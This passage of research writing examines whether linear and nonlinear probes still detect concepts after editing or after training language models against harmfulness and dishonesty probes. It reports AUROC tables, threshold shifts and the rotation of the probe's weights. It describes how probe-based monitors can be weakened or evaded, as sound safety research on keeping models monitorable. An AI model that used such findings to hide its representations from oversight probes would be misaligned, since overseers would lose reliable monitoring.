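In Fel and colleagues' experiments on DINOv2, an image model, a refitted linear probe sometimes missed information that the model still represented. They trained the model to classify birds while using several methods to stop it relying on the background. With LEACE applied at one layer, the original probe's AUROC for land or water backgrounds was 0.44 and a refitted linear probe's was 0.59. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. At the edited layer, the land and water classes had the same mean but were spread differently around it,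 and a linear probe cannot use that difference.

After some of the training methods, however, neither the original probe nor a refitted nonlinear one could reliably recover the background from the final layer, which suggests that the information had disappeared from that layer. When a linear refit fails, researchers should therefore try a nonlinear probe and other layers before concluding that a model no longer represents the concept.

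### Refitting probes after training against them

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares three ways of handling the probe during training: freezing it, updating it as the model changes, and retraining it from scratch after every update. Some runs used a single linear probe and others used a set of 16 nonlinear probes. After training, the researchers fitted a new linear probe in every case. The table gives the new probe's AUROC for harmfulness at the best layer.

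| Trained against | Probe during training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| | Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| | Continuously updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| | Retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Harmfulness remained linearly readable in every regime, with a decline of at most 0.04. The researchers tested dishonesty in Qwen3-14B with continuously updated probes, and AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 afterwards.

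A single good layer is enough for a high best-layer score, so that score could hide losses at other layers. For harmfulness, the researchers therefore also refitted a probe at every layer and step. AUROC stayed high almost everywhere, including at layer 19, which supplied the training signal, except at some later layers in the runs with retrained probes.

The refitted probes do not show whether the original monitor would still work. In the frozen regime, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell, and the harmful average crossed the probe's fixed threshold. The two classes remained separable, so this was a shift like the one in the worked example. In the other two regimes, the linear probe's weight vector rotated by up to 90 degrees during training. Both results are good reasons to recheck a monitor's threshold and weights after each round of training, which a developer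 can do by running the new model on the old labelled texts.

A refitted probe may also work only on texts like those used to fit it, so the researchers tested it on other datasets. On the original models' responses to the training prompts, AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.97 to 0.96 after training against one probe and to 0.91 after training against 16. On a separate set of harmful and harmless requests, AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value in both Mistral and Llama.

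The honesty probes did much worse on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Their AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 after. Without the original model as a baseline, this poor transfer could have been mistaken for an effect of training.
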